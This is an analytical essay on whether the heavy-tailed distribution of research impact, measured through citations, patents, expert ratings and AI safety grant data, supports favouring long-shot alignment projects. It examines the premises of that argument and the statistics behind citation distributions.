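# Heavy-tailed research impact as an argument for long-shot alignment work

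## The argument from heavy tails to long shots, and what it assumes

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than people. It is done by AI companies, universities and non-profits funded largely by grants. The work ranges from getting today's chatbots to follow instructions more reliably to looking for a mathematical guarantee that a far more capable system will not deceive its operators. Nobody can pursue all of it, so researchers have to choose which projects to work on, and funders which researchers to support.

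People often argue that because a few research projects account for a large share of all research impact, alignment researchers and funders should prefer projects that will probably fail but would matter greatly if they succeeded. This advice has a long history in philanthropy and venture capital, and it may well be right for some alignment projects. But it rests on several assumptions, which can hold or fail separately.

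### Terms

A long shot is a project with a low probability of success and a large payoff if it succeeds. An incremental project extends existing methods and is likely to yield a modest, usable result. We can compare them by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, illustrated the idea in 2016 with two grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other would have a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Both have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented. The break-even ratio is how many times larger a long shot's payoff must be to offset its lower chance of success, and here it is ten. If the risky grant had only a 2% chance of success, the ratio would be fifty, and the grant would need to prevent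 25,000 deaths to match the certain one.

In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are common enough to supply a large share of the total. Wealth has a heavy tail and human height does not. As Richard Ngo puts it, no man is as tall as 100 people, whereas the richest people are millions of times further from the median than most. The two also differ in how far values above a cut-off exceed it. People taller than two metres exceed that height by a few centimetres on average, and raising the cut-off does not increase the excess. For wealth, the average excess grows with the cut-off, from a couple of million dollars among people with more than a million to several billion among people with more than a billion.

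*Collection of existing material on 'impact being heavy-tailed'*, a set of notes on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists at least half a dozen definitions of a heavy tail. Some require infinite variance, which excludes the lognormal distribution. "Heavy-tailed" is used here in a weaker sense that includes the lognormal, which is safe for most purposes of this kind, according to the notes. A quantity is lognormally distributed if its logarithm follows a bell curve, and sigma is the standard deviation of that logarithm. With a sigma of 1, a project one standard deviation above the median has 2.7 times the median's impact. With a sigma of 2, it has 7.4 times. In a power law (or Pareto) tail, the chance of exceeding x falls as x to the power of minus alpha, where alpha is the tail exponent. Doubling the threshold halves the chance of exceeding it if alpha is 1, and cuts the chance to a quarter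 if alpha is 2. Lognormal and Pareto distributions share a property that the notes call the catastrophe principle: when the sum of several independent draws is extraordinarily large, one enormous draw almost always accounts for it.

Ex ante means as judged when someone chooses the project, and ex post means as known once its results are in. Duncan Sabien, an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations, uses this distinction to defend MIRI's research push of 2020 and 2021, saying that it produced essentially nothing but was still "absolutely the right bet". Both could be true, but we can't judge the bet from its failure alone, because good and bad long shots both usually fail. Foresight, written rho, is the correlation between a forecast made at the time of choice and the logarithm of the eventual impact. When rho is zero, the forecasts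 carry no information about which projects will do better. Counterfactual impact is the difference a project makes compared with what would have happened without it. For example, if you take a taxi home when another available taxi would have reached you a minute later, the first taxi's counterfactual impact is to save you one minute.

### The premises and the gap between them

Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

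1. Impact is very unequal across research projects.
2. Impact in alignment research is unequal in the same way.
3. Long shots have better access to the top of the distribution than incremental projects do.
4. The person choosing can tell good long shots from bad ones.

The conclusion is that the long shots such a person picks have a higher expected value than the incremental projects they could have picked instead.

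Inequality in outcomes alone gives no reason to favour long shots, though people who find the argument persuasive often have only that inequality in mind. Suppose 100 projects of equal cost together yield 100 units of value. One yields 90 units, and the other 99 share the remaining 10, or about 0.1 each, so the best project is worth roughly 890 times a typical one. If nobody can tell the projects apart in advance, each has a 1% chance of being the best and a 99% chance of being one of the rest. Each therefore has an ex ante value of 0.9 plus 0.1, or 1 unit, which is the same as if all 100 were certain to yield exactly 1 unit.

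Now suppose that 20 of the 100 projects are long shots and 80 are incremental. If every project is equally likely to be the winner, there is a 20% chance that the winner is a long shot, and each long shot still has an expected value of 1 unit. If the winner is certain to be a long shot, each long shot has an expected value of about 4.6 units and each incremental project about 0.1. So the case for long shots as a class depends on whether they produce more than their share of the winners. If they do, even someone who can't predict which project will win would gain by picking a long shot at random.

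That gain is fragile, however, because long shots are easy to propose. Suppose word gets round that funders want them, and 980 more proposals arrive that will all yield nothing and that nobody can distinguish from the original 20. The average long shot is now worth 0.09 units, slightly less than an incremental project, even though impact is distributed more unequally than before. Now suppose a reviewer can tell good projects from bad well enough to narrow the original 100 projects to 10 that always include the winner. Those 10 are worth about 9 units each on average. In the world where every project yields exactly 1 unit, the same shortlist would be worth no more than a random one. A heavy tail therefore makes good judgment far more valuable, but it isn't evidence that any reviewer has good judgment.

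### Advocates and critics

Ben Pace, who works on the forum LessWrong, defended something close to the full argument in a public discussion with Ngo, an AI safety researcher. They were discussing whether people who worry about AI should go into policy work, so technical alignment came up only briefly. Ngo wrote up three of Pace's claims, in wording that Pace accepted as broadly accurate. The first was that the impact small groups can have has become much more heavy-tailed since the industrial revolution. The second was that people should therefore put significant effort into re-orienting themselves towards high-variance strategies, ones whose results range from nothing to very large. The third was that AI policy is a poor place either to get big wins or to learn that way of thinking. In Ngo's account, Pace also admitted that almost all of the work is in identifying the particular strategy,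 but believed that talented people can in many cases do this. That belief is the fourth premise, and most of the disagreement about long shots is over whether it is true.

Ngo disagreed with all three claims to varying degrees, partly because someone else would often have done what successful people did. The more useful objection for anyone choosing a project is that a high-impact goal doesn't necessarily call for a high-variance strategy. Ngo argues that a start-up with a crazy business idea should probably not execute it in crazy ways, and that its best bet is to join a well-known accelerator, raise venture capital and follow the standard advice. Similarly, someone can adopt the unusual goal of reducing the risk of human extinction and pursue it with methods that have worked for other movements. An aligned superintelligence would matter immensely, but this doesn't by itself favor long shots,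 because incremental projects may serve the same goal.

Ngo also borrows a finance analogy from the economist Tyler Cowen. Several celebrated investors made fortunes from one sound insight, but their success was weak evidence that they could find another. Similarly, people who noticed early that AI might be dangerous may be right about something large but no better than others at spotting which research project will work.

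The dispute arose because Ngo and Pace had different views of what is missing. Ngo thought that a technical solution to alignment was probable, but that most solutions would need careful oversight, which had perhaps an even chance of happening. Pace thought a technical solution was improbable but likely to be put to good use if anyone found it. So two people can agree about the shape of the distribution and still assign quite different payoffs to the same technical long shot.

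The best-known statement of this argument by a funder is Open Philanthropy's 2016 essay on "hits-based giving". Open Philanthropy said it was willing to fund work with a more than 90% chance of failure if the expected value was high enough, and it suspected that a few enormous successes account for much of what philanthropy achieves. It gave three reasons to think that maximising expected value will often mean making risky grants. First, some past gifts with no clear prospect of success had vast effects, including the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which helped start the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the work that led to the contraceptive pill. Second, philanthropists do not need to make a profit or justify themselves to a wide audience, so they can fund ideas that others cannot. Third, venture capital, which faces a similar problem, earns most of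 its returns from a few investments.

These are reasons for the third premise, and the historical one is the weakest, since we remember the Green Revolution because it worked. The essay concedes that survivorship bias is possible and that the number of failures behind each success is unknown, but replies that the examples do not come from a huge pool. On the fourth premise, it says that hits are "rare and probably hard to predict", but that some risky projects are much more promising than others. A funder can improve its odds by asking how important, neglected and tractable a problem is, how much good the best plausible case would do, and what the best-informed people it trusts think.

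The essay does not prefer risk for its own sake. It treats its two example grants, which have equal expected value, as equally good, and the choice between them depends on the details. The funder's current policy, Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, keeps that neutrality but is slightly more cautious. The funder's staff suspect that their models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and failed bets can do real harm. Uncertainty can therefore be a practical reason to take the safer option even when the riskier one looks better on paper. The policy also rules out funding a project when nobody is sure what success would look like.

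AI safety researchers had the same dispute in May 2026. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, Braun (2026) wished that the median AI safety researcher were "much more ambitious" and complained that job and funding incentives are biased against ambition. He thanked people whose ambitious directions had not worked out, including those whose work many others could see at the time would lead nowhere. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety lab Redwood Research, replied that he would rather praise directions that one is glad people pursued, at least given what was known beforehand. He included the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theory group whose founder, Paul Christiano, has given numerical estimates of its chances of success. He thought mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from the inside how neural networks compute their answers, had probably been bad for the field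 overall because of what its researchers could have done instead. He also thought LessWrong's users were "too enthusiastic and credulous about novel ambitious research directions".

Braun answered that the crux was the difference in expected value between ambitious and incremental work, and counted some mechanistic interpretability as ambitious work with a high expected value. This exchange should worry anyone relying on the fourth premise, because two experienced researchers disagreed about whether one of the field's largest bets had been a good one, even with years of results to judge it by. Another commenter, with grant-making experience, thought that only a few dozen people are equipped to evaluate ambitious proposals seriously, and that those people tend to have strong opinions and favoured directions of their own. Ngo objected that trying to be ambitious often makes research worse,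 because it closes people off from interesting directions that they do not yet know how to scale.

Shlegeris accepted the complaint about incentives for jobs, since AI companies push their staff towards problems that matter to the companies now, but he doubted it for funding. Max Nadeau, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, could quickly recall about $40 million in grants over the previous year for mathematical work aimed at higher-assurance safety, by people trying to reduce the risk of misaligned AI. Nadeau did not think this settled the matter, but larger sums soon followed. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) said it expected to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2026, up from $351 million in 2025. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that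 does rigorous alignment research. Another $10 million went to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to start an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

These grants make it hard to argue that ambitious alignment work cannot find money, though they show only that one funder thinks the work is worth backing. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution argues for ambition on the grounds that frontier AI systems can now make real progress on theory, and that theoretical work offers more ways to check whether a result is right than experiments aimed at improving a metric do. This argument makes testable claims about the odds of a particular kind of project and does not appeal to heavy tails.

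The premises are best checked in order: how unequal research impact is, whether impact in alignment is similarly unequal, whether riskier projects are more valuable on average, and whether anyone can identify the best projects or people in advance. If a project passes these checks, its estimated value still needs to be discounted for error. It makes sense to ask how many long shots to try, and which to try first, only after these steps.

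## Measuring how unequal research impact is

The premise that impact is very unequal across research projects is the easiest of the four to check, because researchers have counted the citations of tens of millions of papers. But their estimates of the inequality can differ several-fold depending on what they count, whose work they include and what they accept as a measure of impact.

### Unit, population and metric

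Research impact can be measured per paper, per project or per person. Most of the data are about papers, but funders and researchers choose projects, which usually produce several papers each. Suppose the top 1% of papers in a field hold 12% of its citations, which is realistic. If every project consisted of ten papers drawn independently from that field, the top 1% of projects would hold only 3 or 4% of citations, because highly cited and little-cited papers within a project would partly average out. If a project's papers tend to succeed or fail together, projects are nearly as unequal as papers. A person's total depends on both how much they publish and how good the work is.

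Which papers are counted matters just as much. In the review *Citation models and research evaluation*, Traag (2022) points out that every citation distribution is specific to a particular set of papers. If the set spans several fields, some of the inequality comes from differences in how those fields cite. If it spans several years, some comes from older papers having had longer to collect citations. Leaving out uncited papers makes research look more equal, and so does leaving out projects that failed before producing a paper, which no citation database can include.

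As for the metric, the main options are citations, money and expert judgment. Citations supply by far the most evidence.

### The shape of the citation distribution

Much of the modern work starts from Redner's 1998 paper *How Popular is Your Paper?*, which examined 783,339 papers from 1981 and the 6.7 million citations they had received by June 1997. About 47% of the papers had no citations, and more than 80% had ten or fewer. Sixty-four had more than 1,000, and the most-cited had 8,907. No single formula fit the whole range, but the 12,000 most-cited papers followed a power law fairly well, with a density exponent near 3.

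A density exponent describes how quickly the number of papers with exactly x citations falls as x grows. It is one more than the tail exponent alpha, so a density exponent of 3 means an alpha of 2. Many papers use the letter alpha for the density exponent, which makes their results easy to misread. In Redner's data, 282 papers had more than 500 citations and 64 had more than 1,000. That is a fall by a factor of 4.4, close to the factor of 4 that an alpha of 2 would give.

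A power law appears as a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes, but samples from other distributions can look straight too. A straight line is therefore not proof of a power law, though people often treat it as one. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, which does not have a heavy tail, and all three samples looked roughly straight. A lognormal is a parabola on these axes. Its slope at x is −1 − (ln x − mu)/sigma², where mu is the average of the logarithm, so the slope steepens by 2.3/sigma² each time x grows tenfold. With a sigma of 2, as in their example, this change in slope is less than 0.6, which is hard to see among a few scattered points.

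Even in a large sample, a lognormal distribution can be hard to tell from a power law. Rodríguez Navarro and Brito (2018), in *Probability and expected frequency of breakthroughs*, simulated 150,000 papers with lognormal citations and fitted a power law to those with between 50 and 400. The fitted power law matched a large part of the tail and departed clearly from the simulated data only among the 20 most-cited papers.

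Fitting a straight line to a histogram can also give the wrong exponent. When Clauset and colleagues tried this on artificial data with a true density exponent of 2.5, they got values between 1.2 and 1.5. An exponent below 2 would imply an infinite average, so an error of this size could make a moderately unequal field look like one in which the biggest success accounts for nearly all the impact. They recommend estimating the exponent by maximum likelihood, which picks the value that makes the observed data most probable, then generating many artificial datasets from the fitted power law and rejecting it if the real data fit worse than at least 90% of them do. Even if this test doesn't reject the power law, a rival such as the lognormal may fit better, so the two still need to be compared.

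*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) still uses this shortcut. It concludes that a power law fits the citations of AI papers well from an R², a measure of how closely points follow a fitted curve, of around 0.8. We can't tell from that figure whether a lognormal would fit better. *StatCite* (2026), which covers papers in statistics, also found a roughly straight line but inferred only that the distribution is heavy-tailed, which is a safer conclusion.

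When researchers compare candidate distributions within a single field, the pure power law usually fits worse than the alternatives. In *Distributions for Cited Articles from Individual Subjects and Years*, Thelwall and Wilson (2014) fitted three distributions to about ten years of citations for up to 5,000 articles from 2004 in each of 20 subjects. The three were a power law, a lognormal and a "hooked" power law, which adds a constant to the citation count and so bends at the low end. Among all articles with at least one citation, the lognormal and the hooked power law both fitted better than the pure power law in every subject. But in the part of the tail that suited the power law best, the three mostly fitted equally well. The test rules out a pure power law for the whole distribution but gives little evidence about the far tail, which matters most for long shots.

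Yun, Ahn and Lee (2018), in *On the Heterogeneous Distributions in Paper Citations*, used 42 million records published between 1996 and 2016 to study how many citations each paper gained in a given year. Within 309 narrow subject categories, a lognormal fitted best 73% of the time. With all subjects pooled, the best fit was sometimes a lognormal and sometimes a power law. They suggest that the mix of subjects could explain this, since lognormals with different averages can resemble a power law when combined. Subjects differ enough for this to happen. In Thelwall and Wilson's fits, a typical cited article in biochemistry had about four times as many citations as one in algebra and number theory. The best fit also depended on the metric. When Yun and colleagues divided each paper's citations by the average for its journal and year, the best fit in 83% of cases was a power law with a cut-off,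 which falls faster at its far end than a pure power law.

The strongest evidence for a tail heavier than lognormal comes from physics. In *Runaway Events Dominate the Heavy Tail of Citation Distributions*, Golosovsky and Solomon (2012) counted the citations that 418,438 physics papers from the 1980s had received by 2008. A lognormal distribution fitted the papers with fewer than 400 citations but predicted too few papers above that. A power law with a density exponent of 3.15 fitted 99.955% of the papers, but even it predicted too few with more than 1,000 citations, of which there were 190. Some of this excess may come from combining papers from ten years and 82 journals.

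Traag concludes that a lognormal is the most reasonable assumption and that power-law tails most likely arise from mixtures. *Fractional stochastic model of citation dynamics with memory and volatility* (2025) places real distributions between a lognormal and a power law. Someone choosing a project can sensibly start with a lognormal and then check how much the answer changes under a power law.

### How much the top holds

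Both distributions have a simple formula for the share of the total held by the top fraction q. For a lognormal, it is Phi(sigma − z). Phi(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below x, and z is the number of standard deviations above the mean that only a fraction q exceeds, which is 2.33 for the top 1%. The formula works because weighting each paper by its citations moves the bell curve of the logarithm to the right by sigma standard deviations without changing its width. A cut-off that was z standard deviations above the mean is then only z − sigma above it.

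If impact follows a Pareto distribution with alpha greater than 1, the top fraction q accounts for q^(1 − 1/alpha) of the total. The cut-off for this group is the minimum value times q^(−1/alpha). The average above any cut-off is a fixed multiple of that cut-off, so the group's average is q^(−1/alpha) times the overall average. Multiplying this ratio by q gives the group's share.

Traag reports that Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, and found that the results followed a lognormal distribution with a sigma squared of about 1.3, or a sigma of about 1.14. The table compares this distribution with lognormals that use the smallest and largest sigmas Thelwall and Wilson fitted to cited articles, and with a Pareto distribution whose alpha is 2.

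| Top fraction | Lognormal, sigma 0.99 (literature) | Lognormal, sigma 1.14 | Lognormal, sigma 1.67 (rehabilitation) | Pareto, alpha 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39% | 44% | 65% | 32% |
| 1% | 9% | 12% | 26% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 2.6% | 8% | 3.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 2% | 1% |

The top 1% of papers hold roughly 10% of the total, or 26% at the high end. That is very unequal, but it does not support the claim that a handful of papers account for nearly all the impact. Sigma would have to be 2.33 for the top 1% to hold even half of the total, and 3.72 for the top 0.01% to do so. The example in the previous section, where the best of 100 projects yields 90% of the value, corresponds to a sigma of about 3.6.

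Redner's counts allow a check that doesn't rely on either formula. His 12,000 most-cited papers were 1.5% of the total, and the thresholds he gives imply that they held at least a fifth of all citations. A lognormal would give them 15% and a Pareto 12%. The real figure is higher at least partly because he pooled every field and included papers that nobody cited. Even so, his most-cited paper had only 0.13% of the citations, so the 64 papers with more than 1,000 citations had at most 8.5% between them. Citations also used to be more concentrated. Traag reports that Larivière, Gingras and Archambault found that the share of papers attracting 80% of citations rose from a few per cent in the early twentieth century to between 25 and 30%.

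These shares also limit how unlikely a long shot's success can be before an average project becomes the better bet. With a sigma of 1.14, a paper in the top 1% has on average about 12 times as many citations as the average paper. If success means reaching the top 1% and failure yields nothing, a long shot needs about an 8% chance of success to match an average project of the same cost. If success means reaching the top 0.01%, the multiple is about 50 under the lognormal and 100 under the Pareto, so the required chance falls to 2% or 1%. The choice between the two distributions therefore changes the required chance by a factor of two for the top 0.01% and hardly at all for the top 1%. A project with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success would need a payoff of 1,000 times the average to break even, and citation data provide few examples of that.

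### Patents, inventions and expert ratings

Financial returns are often more unequal than citations. In *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, Scherer and Harhoff (2000) examined eight datasets on inventions and innovations from companies and universities. The top 10% produced between 48% and 93% of the returns, whereas the top 10% of papers within a field receive about 44% of the citations. If the returns were lognormal, those shares would imply a sigma between 1.2 and 2.8. With a sigma of 2.8, the top 1% would produce two thirds of the value and the top 0.01% about a sixth.

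Estimates for patents are broadly similar. *Apportioning value in patent portfolio license and sale agreements* summarises figures that the economist Ariel Pakes published in 1986. The top 10% of patents held 69% of the total value in France, 56% in the UK and 47% in Germany, while the bottom half held between 2% and 7%. These figures are better evidence than citations that a few successes supply most of the value. But they measure what an invention earned for its owner, which depends on the size of the market and on whether competitors could copy it. A result that anyone can use freely might earn its discoverers nothing even if it greatly benefits the world.

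Expert ratings measure scientific value more closely and cover whole projects. The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research in the EU, asked panels of scientists to grade a random sample of about 40% of the projects completed under its first funding programme, two years after each ended. *The ERC pioneering years* (ERC, 2024) reports that the panels rated 20% of projects as breakthroughs, 58% as major advances and 20% as incremental, and found no appreciable contribution in the remaining 2%. A breakthrough had to create or rapidly change a paradigm, or provide findings or tools that transformed how a field operates.

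Impact could be very unequal even with breakthroughs this common, because the four rating categories don't show how much more valuable one result is than another. Suppose a breakthrough is worth ten times as much as a major advance, and an incremental result a tenth as much. Breakthroughs then account for 77% of the value. If a breakthrough is worth 100 times as much as a major advance, they account for 97%. The panels did not estimate these ratios, and two projects rated as breakthroughs could differ a hundredfold in value. The sample also includes only proposals that had won a very competitive grant, so it leaves out most of the weaker work. The ratings are not fully independent of citations, because panel members received a citation analysis for each project, although the ERC told them to use it only as support.

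### Whether citations measure value

Nobody can observe research quality directly, which Traag calls the fundamental problem of research evaluation. The usual substitute is to compare citations with prizes. Rodríguez Navarro and Brito argue that citations track scientific importance, because countries and institutions with more Nobel-winning work also do better on citation measures. But they warn against applying this to single papers, since some Nobel-winning discoveries attracted little notice for years.

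In *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, Simkin (2021) compared prizewinners with a list of the 100,000 most-cited scientists. Of 97 recent Nobel laureates, 90 were on the list, though only 45 were among the top 6,000. The match was much worse in mathematics, where only 6 of the 22 Abel Prize winners were on the list. Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, was not. Still, fewer than 1% of mathematicians made the list, so Abel Prize winners appeared nearly 30 times as often as chance would predict. Citations evidently reflect value to some extent, but they are a poor guide to how much more valuable one piece of work is than another.

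One reason is cumulative advantage, the tendency of papers that already have citations to attract more. In Derek de Solla Price's 1976 model, each new paper cites earlier ones with a probability proportional to the citations they already have, plus a constant so that uncited papers can also be cited. This produces a power-law tail even if all the papers are equally good.

In *Theory of citing*, Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011) used misprints to identify a mechanism for this, the copying of citations. If two papers give the same wrong page number for a reference, one author probably copied it from the other or from a shared source. Of the 4,301 citations to a famous 1973 physics paper, 196 contained misprints. Only 45 of the misprints were distinct, and one appeared 78 times. If each distinct misprint arose independently only once, authors copied the other 151, or 77%. From twelve well-known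 papers, they estimated that scientists copy 70–90% of their citations from other reference lists. Critics pointed out that someone who copies a reference may still have read the paper, but copying does mean that one citation can easily lead to another.

They then built a model in which every paper is equally good. Each author picks five earlier papers at random, cites them, and copies each of their references with a probability of 14%. A paper with K citations therefore gains new ones at a rate proportional to 1 + 0.14K, so one with 100 citations gains them 15 times as fast as one with none. The model gives any paper a 1 in 420 chance of reaching 500 citations, which predicts about 44 such papers out of 18,500. *Physical Review D*, the journal they were modelling, had 44 among its roughly 18,500 papers. If authors had instead made the same number of citations independently and at random,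 a given paper's chance of reaching 500 would have been about 1 in 10^500.

This is a serious problem for anyone who infers unequal quality from unequal citations alone. But the match is less impressive than it looks, because the model's most-cited papers are the oldest ones. Among papers of the same age, the model predicts an exponential distribution, whereas Redner found a heavy tail among papers from a single year. Simkin and Roychowdhury revised the model so that authors pick only recent papers and copy citations from those. This version produces a heavy tail for papers of the same age, but only up to about 200 citations. To produce papers with thousands of citations, they had to add growth in the literature and differences in "fitness", meaning that some papers are inherently more likely to attract citations.

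Golosovsky and Solomon's data also suggest that papers differ in some lasting way. They followed 89 physics papers from 1984 that each had 30 or 31 citations by the end of 1986. By 2008 their totals ranged from 40 to 2,254. If only past citations mattered, papers with nearly the same start should have ended up with much closer totals. Traag adds that a correlation between past and future citations is not evidence of cumulative advantage on its own. A paper that steadily attracts ten citations a year will have more of both than a paper that attracts one, even if no author ever looks at a citation count. However, lasting differences need not be differences in quality. Simkin later built a model in which the chance of copying a citation depends on how many citations the cited paper's author already has. It reproduced the pattern of some scientists having several highly cited papers without assuming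 that anyone was more talented.

Most plausibly, papers do differ and cumulative advantage magnifies the differences. Traag describes a model by Wang, Song and Barabási in which a paper gains citations at a rate that depends on its inherent appeal, its existing citations and its age. Its eventual citation count is proportional to e^lambda − 1, where lambda is its appeal. A paper with a lambda of 4 ends up with about eight times as many citations as one with a lambda of 2. If value is proportional to lambda, citations rank papers correctly but greatly exaggerate the gaps between them.

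Citations can also understate the value of the most important work, because people stop citing a result's source once it becomes common knowledge, as Traag notes of the Nash equilibrium. The returns on inventions, which don't depend on reference lists, are at least as unequal as citations, so copied citations can't be the whole explanation for unequal impact. But a hundredfold lead in citations is still weak evidence of a hundredfold lead in value, which limits how well citations can be used to estimate a long shot's payoff.

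## Deciding whether alignment impact is skewed in the same way

Most alignment researchers hope to make a catastrophe caused by AI less likely, but nobody can observe how likely one is. Researchers can measure a project's impact by counting its citations, checking whether developers use its results to train leading models, or estimating how much it reduced the probability of catastrophe. The last measure is the closest to what matters, but it has the least data.

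### What data exist

Citations in AI safety are very unequal. *AI safety*, a data page from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), counts 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 with an author at an American organisation. They average 48.1 citations each. A highly cited subset of 1,643 articles averages 235.3, so about 14% of the articles received 68% of the citations. If the distribution were lognormal, its sigma would be about 1.55, and the top 1% of articles would have 22% of the citations. Citations to papers from a single field and year are less unequal, with a sigma of 1.14. But ETO defines AI safety broadly and pools six years, and both choices add inequality.

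Research on bias in AI systems, a neighbouring field, looks even more unequal. *Whose fairness?* (2026) examined 692 papers and found a median of 9 citations and a mean of 93.5. If the citations are lognormal, the mean divided by the median is e^(sigma²/2), so sigma is about 2.2 and the top 1% of papers would have over 40% of the citations. The top 1% is only seven papers, though, so a few famous ones could account for this.

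Neither dataset isolates alignment research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 LessWrong post, comes closer. It uses a language model to classify every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences since 2019, and finds 2,328 on AI safety, including 657 on interpretability and 457 on alignment training. But it leaves citations to future work, and 91% of the papers date from 2024 or later, so citation counts would not be very informative yet. The dataset also leaves out preprints, reports and blog posts, where much alignment research appears. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts citations for 438 academic and 255 corporate papers on safety and reliability, but it totals them by research area, which hides any differences between projects.

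Nobody has published a list of the alignment results that developers use to train leading models, or an estimate of how much each contributes. Adoption is probably more unequal than citations, because a paper can cite fifty others while a training process has room for only a limited number of methods. If developers used techniques from, say, ten of the 457 alignment-training papers, about 2% of those papers would account for all the adoption. Adoption also depends on whether a method improves a product, and a method can do that without making a catastrophe less likely.

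No one has measured how much any project reduced the probability of catastrophe. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* reports that scoring papers for their relevance to existential risk would have been preferable, but that language models judge this poorly and people's judgments can conflict.

The closest thing to data is a small experiment. *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere, 2022) asked six researchers to estimate the counterfactual value of nine grants about four years after the funder made them. Most participants valued the grants by two methods, discussed them for an hour and then divided about 100 units of value between them. Many gave most of the value to a single grant and considered several others nearly worthless. Before the discussion, one researcher gave 71% of the value to a grant for research on the global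 politics of AI at Oxford and 21% to the next best, leaving 8% for the other seven. Sempere describes the overall pattern as similar to a power law, though a bit flatter.

This is weak evidence about the grants themselves. When the same person valued the same grant by both methods, the two 90% intervals often did not overlap. The final estimates agreed better, but by then the participants had heard each other's views. Even so, one researcher's final interval for a grant was 48 to 90 and another's was −16 to 54, so they still disagreed about whether it could have done harm. Several of the grants also went to policy work or training rather than alignment research. People who already believe that impact is heavy-tailed will also tend to divide 100 units accordingly.

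### Why the skew could be strong

With so little data, the case for strong skew is mostly theoretical. Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020), in *Counterproductive Altruism*, point out that estimating a charity's effectiveness usually means multiplying many independent quantities, so they expect effectiveness to be at least lognormally distributed. The same could apply to alignment, where a project might matter only to the extent that it addresses a real problem, its method works and continues to work on more capable systems, and developers use it.

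The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. A sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve, so a product of many independent factors tends towards a lognormal. Its sigma squared is the sum of the factors' sigmas squared. Suppose each factor has a sigma of 0.69, so that moving up one standard deviation doubles a project's score on that factor. The top 1% of projects then account for 13% of the total impact with three factors, 22% with five and 45% with ten.

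Sempere gives an example of such a product, for the Oxford group that received the grant for research on global politics. He multiplied a 1–30% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2030, a 10–50% chance that it would come from Britain, an 80–100% chance that DeepMind would then be the developer, and an improvement of 0.1 to 10 percentage points in the odds of a good outcome. If we treat these ranges as lognormals, the product has a sigma of about 1.8. Its median is 0.01 percentage points of risk reduction and its mean is 0.05, five times higher. (Sempere reports 0.52, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.)

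But a sigma of 1.8 here describes uncertainty about one project's impact rather than how much impact differs between projects. The date of AGI affects the value of almost all alignment work, so not knowing it widens every estimate without making one project better than another. Only factors that differ between projects add to the skew, and there may be fewer of those than the theory suggests.

Those factors may not be independent either. A method meant for systems far more capable than today's is often harder to test and less attractive to developers now. If one factor tends to be low when another is high, their product can vary less than either of them. If all the factors rise and fall together, the skew becomes extreme. Five factors, each with a sigma of 0.69, would then give a product with a sigma of about 3.5, and the top 1% of projects would hold 87% of the impact. Nobody knows which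 of these cases is closer to the truth, so a sigma between about 1.1 and 2.2 is only a reasonable working assumption for alignment.

If most alignment work achieves nothing, its impact is strongly skewed but not necessarily heavy-tailed. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a 2026 post by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, wrote that "most work in any field is useless" and that it would be surprising if alignment were any different. Suppose this is right and 90% of projects are worthless. The other 10% then hold all the value, which is far more unequal than citations. But if those useful projects are all equally good, each is worth only ten times the average, and a long shot with less than a 10% chance of being one of them is a worse bet than a project picked at random.

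### When several projects share the credit

*Critique of the notion that impact follows a power-law distribution*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the opposite view. It argues that every outcome depends on the people who contributed before and after any given action, and on those who influenced the decision to take it. If we divided the credit among all of them, no individual would be orders of magnitude ahead of the rest. The essay accepts that it matters a great deal whether an action helps, does nothing or does harm, and denies only that actions that clearly help differ vastly in impact. In March 2024 its author dropped the original title, "There are no massive differences in impact between individuals", and softened some of the conclusions.

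The argument works best where safety needs several parts that are useless on their own. Suppose avoiding a catastrophe takes five things: a description of what the AI system should do, a training method that achieves it, a test that detects failures, security against theft of the model, and a developer willing to wait for the test results. If any one is missing, the whole benefit is lost. Each part's counterfactual impact is therefore the entire benefit, and the five impacts add up to five times the benefit. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, avoids this overcounting by averaging what each part adds over every order in which the parts could be added. It gives each part a fifth of the benefit. Both methods value the five parts equally, even if the work on one of them gets all the recognition.

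However, someone choosing a project needs to know its counterfactual impact, not its share of the credit. Two projects can differ enormously in counterfactual impact even if neither would achieve anything alone. Needing other parts still reduces a long shot's expected impact. If the other four parts each have an independent 50% chance of arriving in time, a perfect solution to the fifth has only a 6% chance of being useful. People ignore this when they count the full value of a safe outcome as their project's impact.

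Credit is also hard to trace because unproductive projects can lead to productive ones. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Neel Nanda, a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, recalls that an early internship in AI safety theory was "kind of useless impact wise". Another internship wasn't particularly impactful either, but it showed him that AI safety was a realistic career. If we count projects like these as worthless, impact will look more skewed than it is.

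### The ceiling on risk reduction

If the probability of catastrophe is 20%, no project can lower it by more than 20 percentage points. Impact measured as a reduction in that probability therefore has a finite average and can't follow a power law indefinitely.

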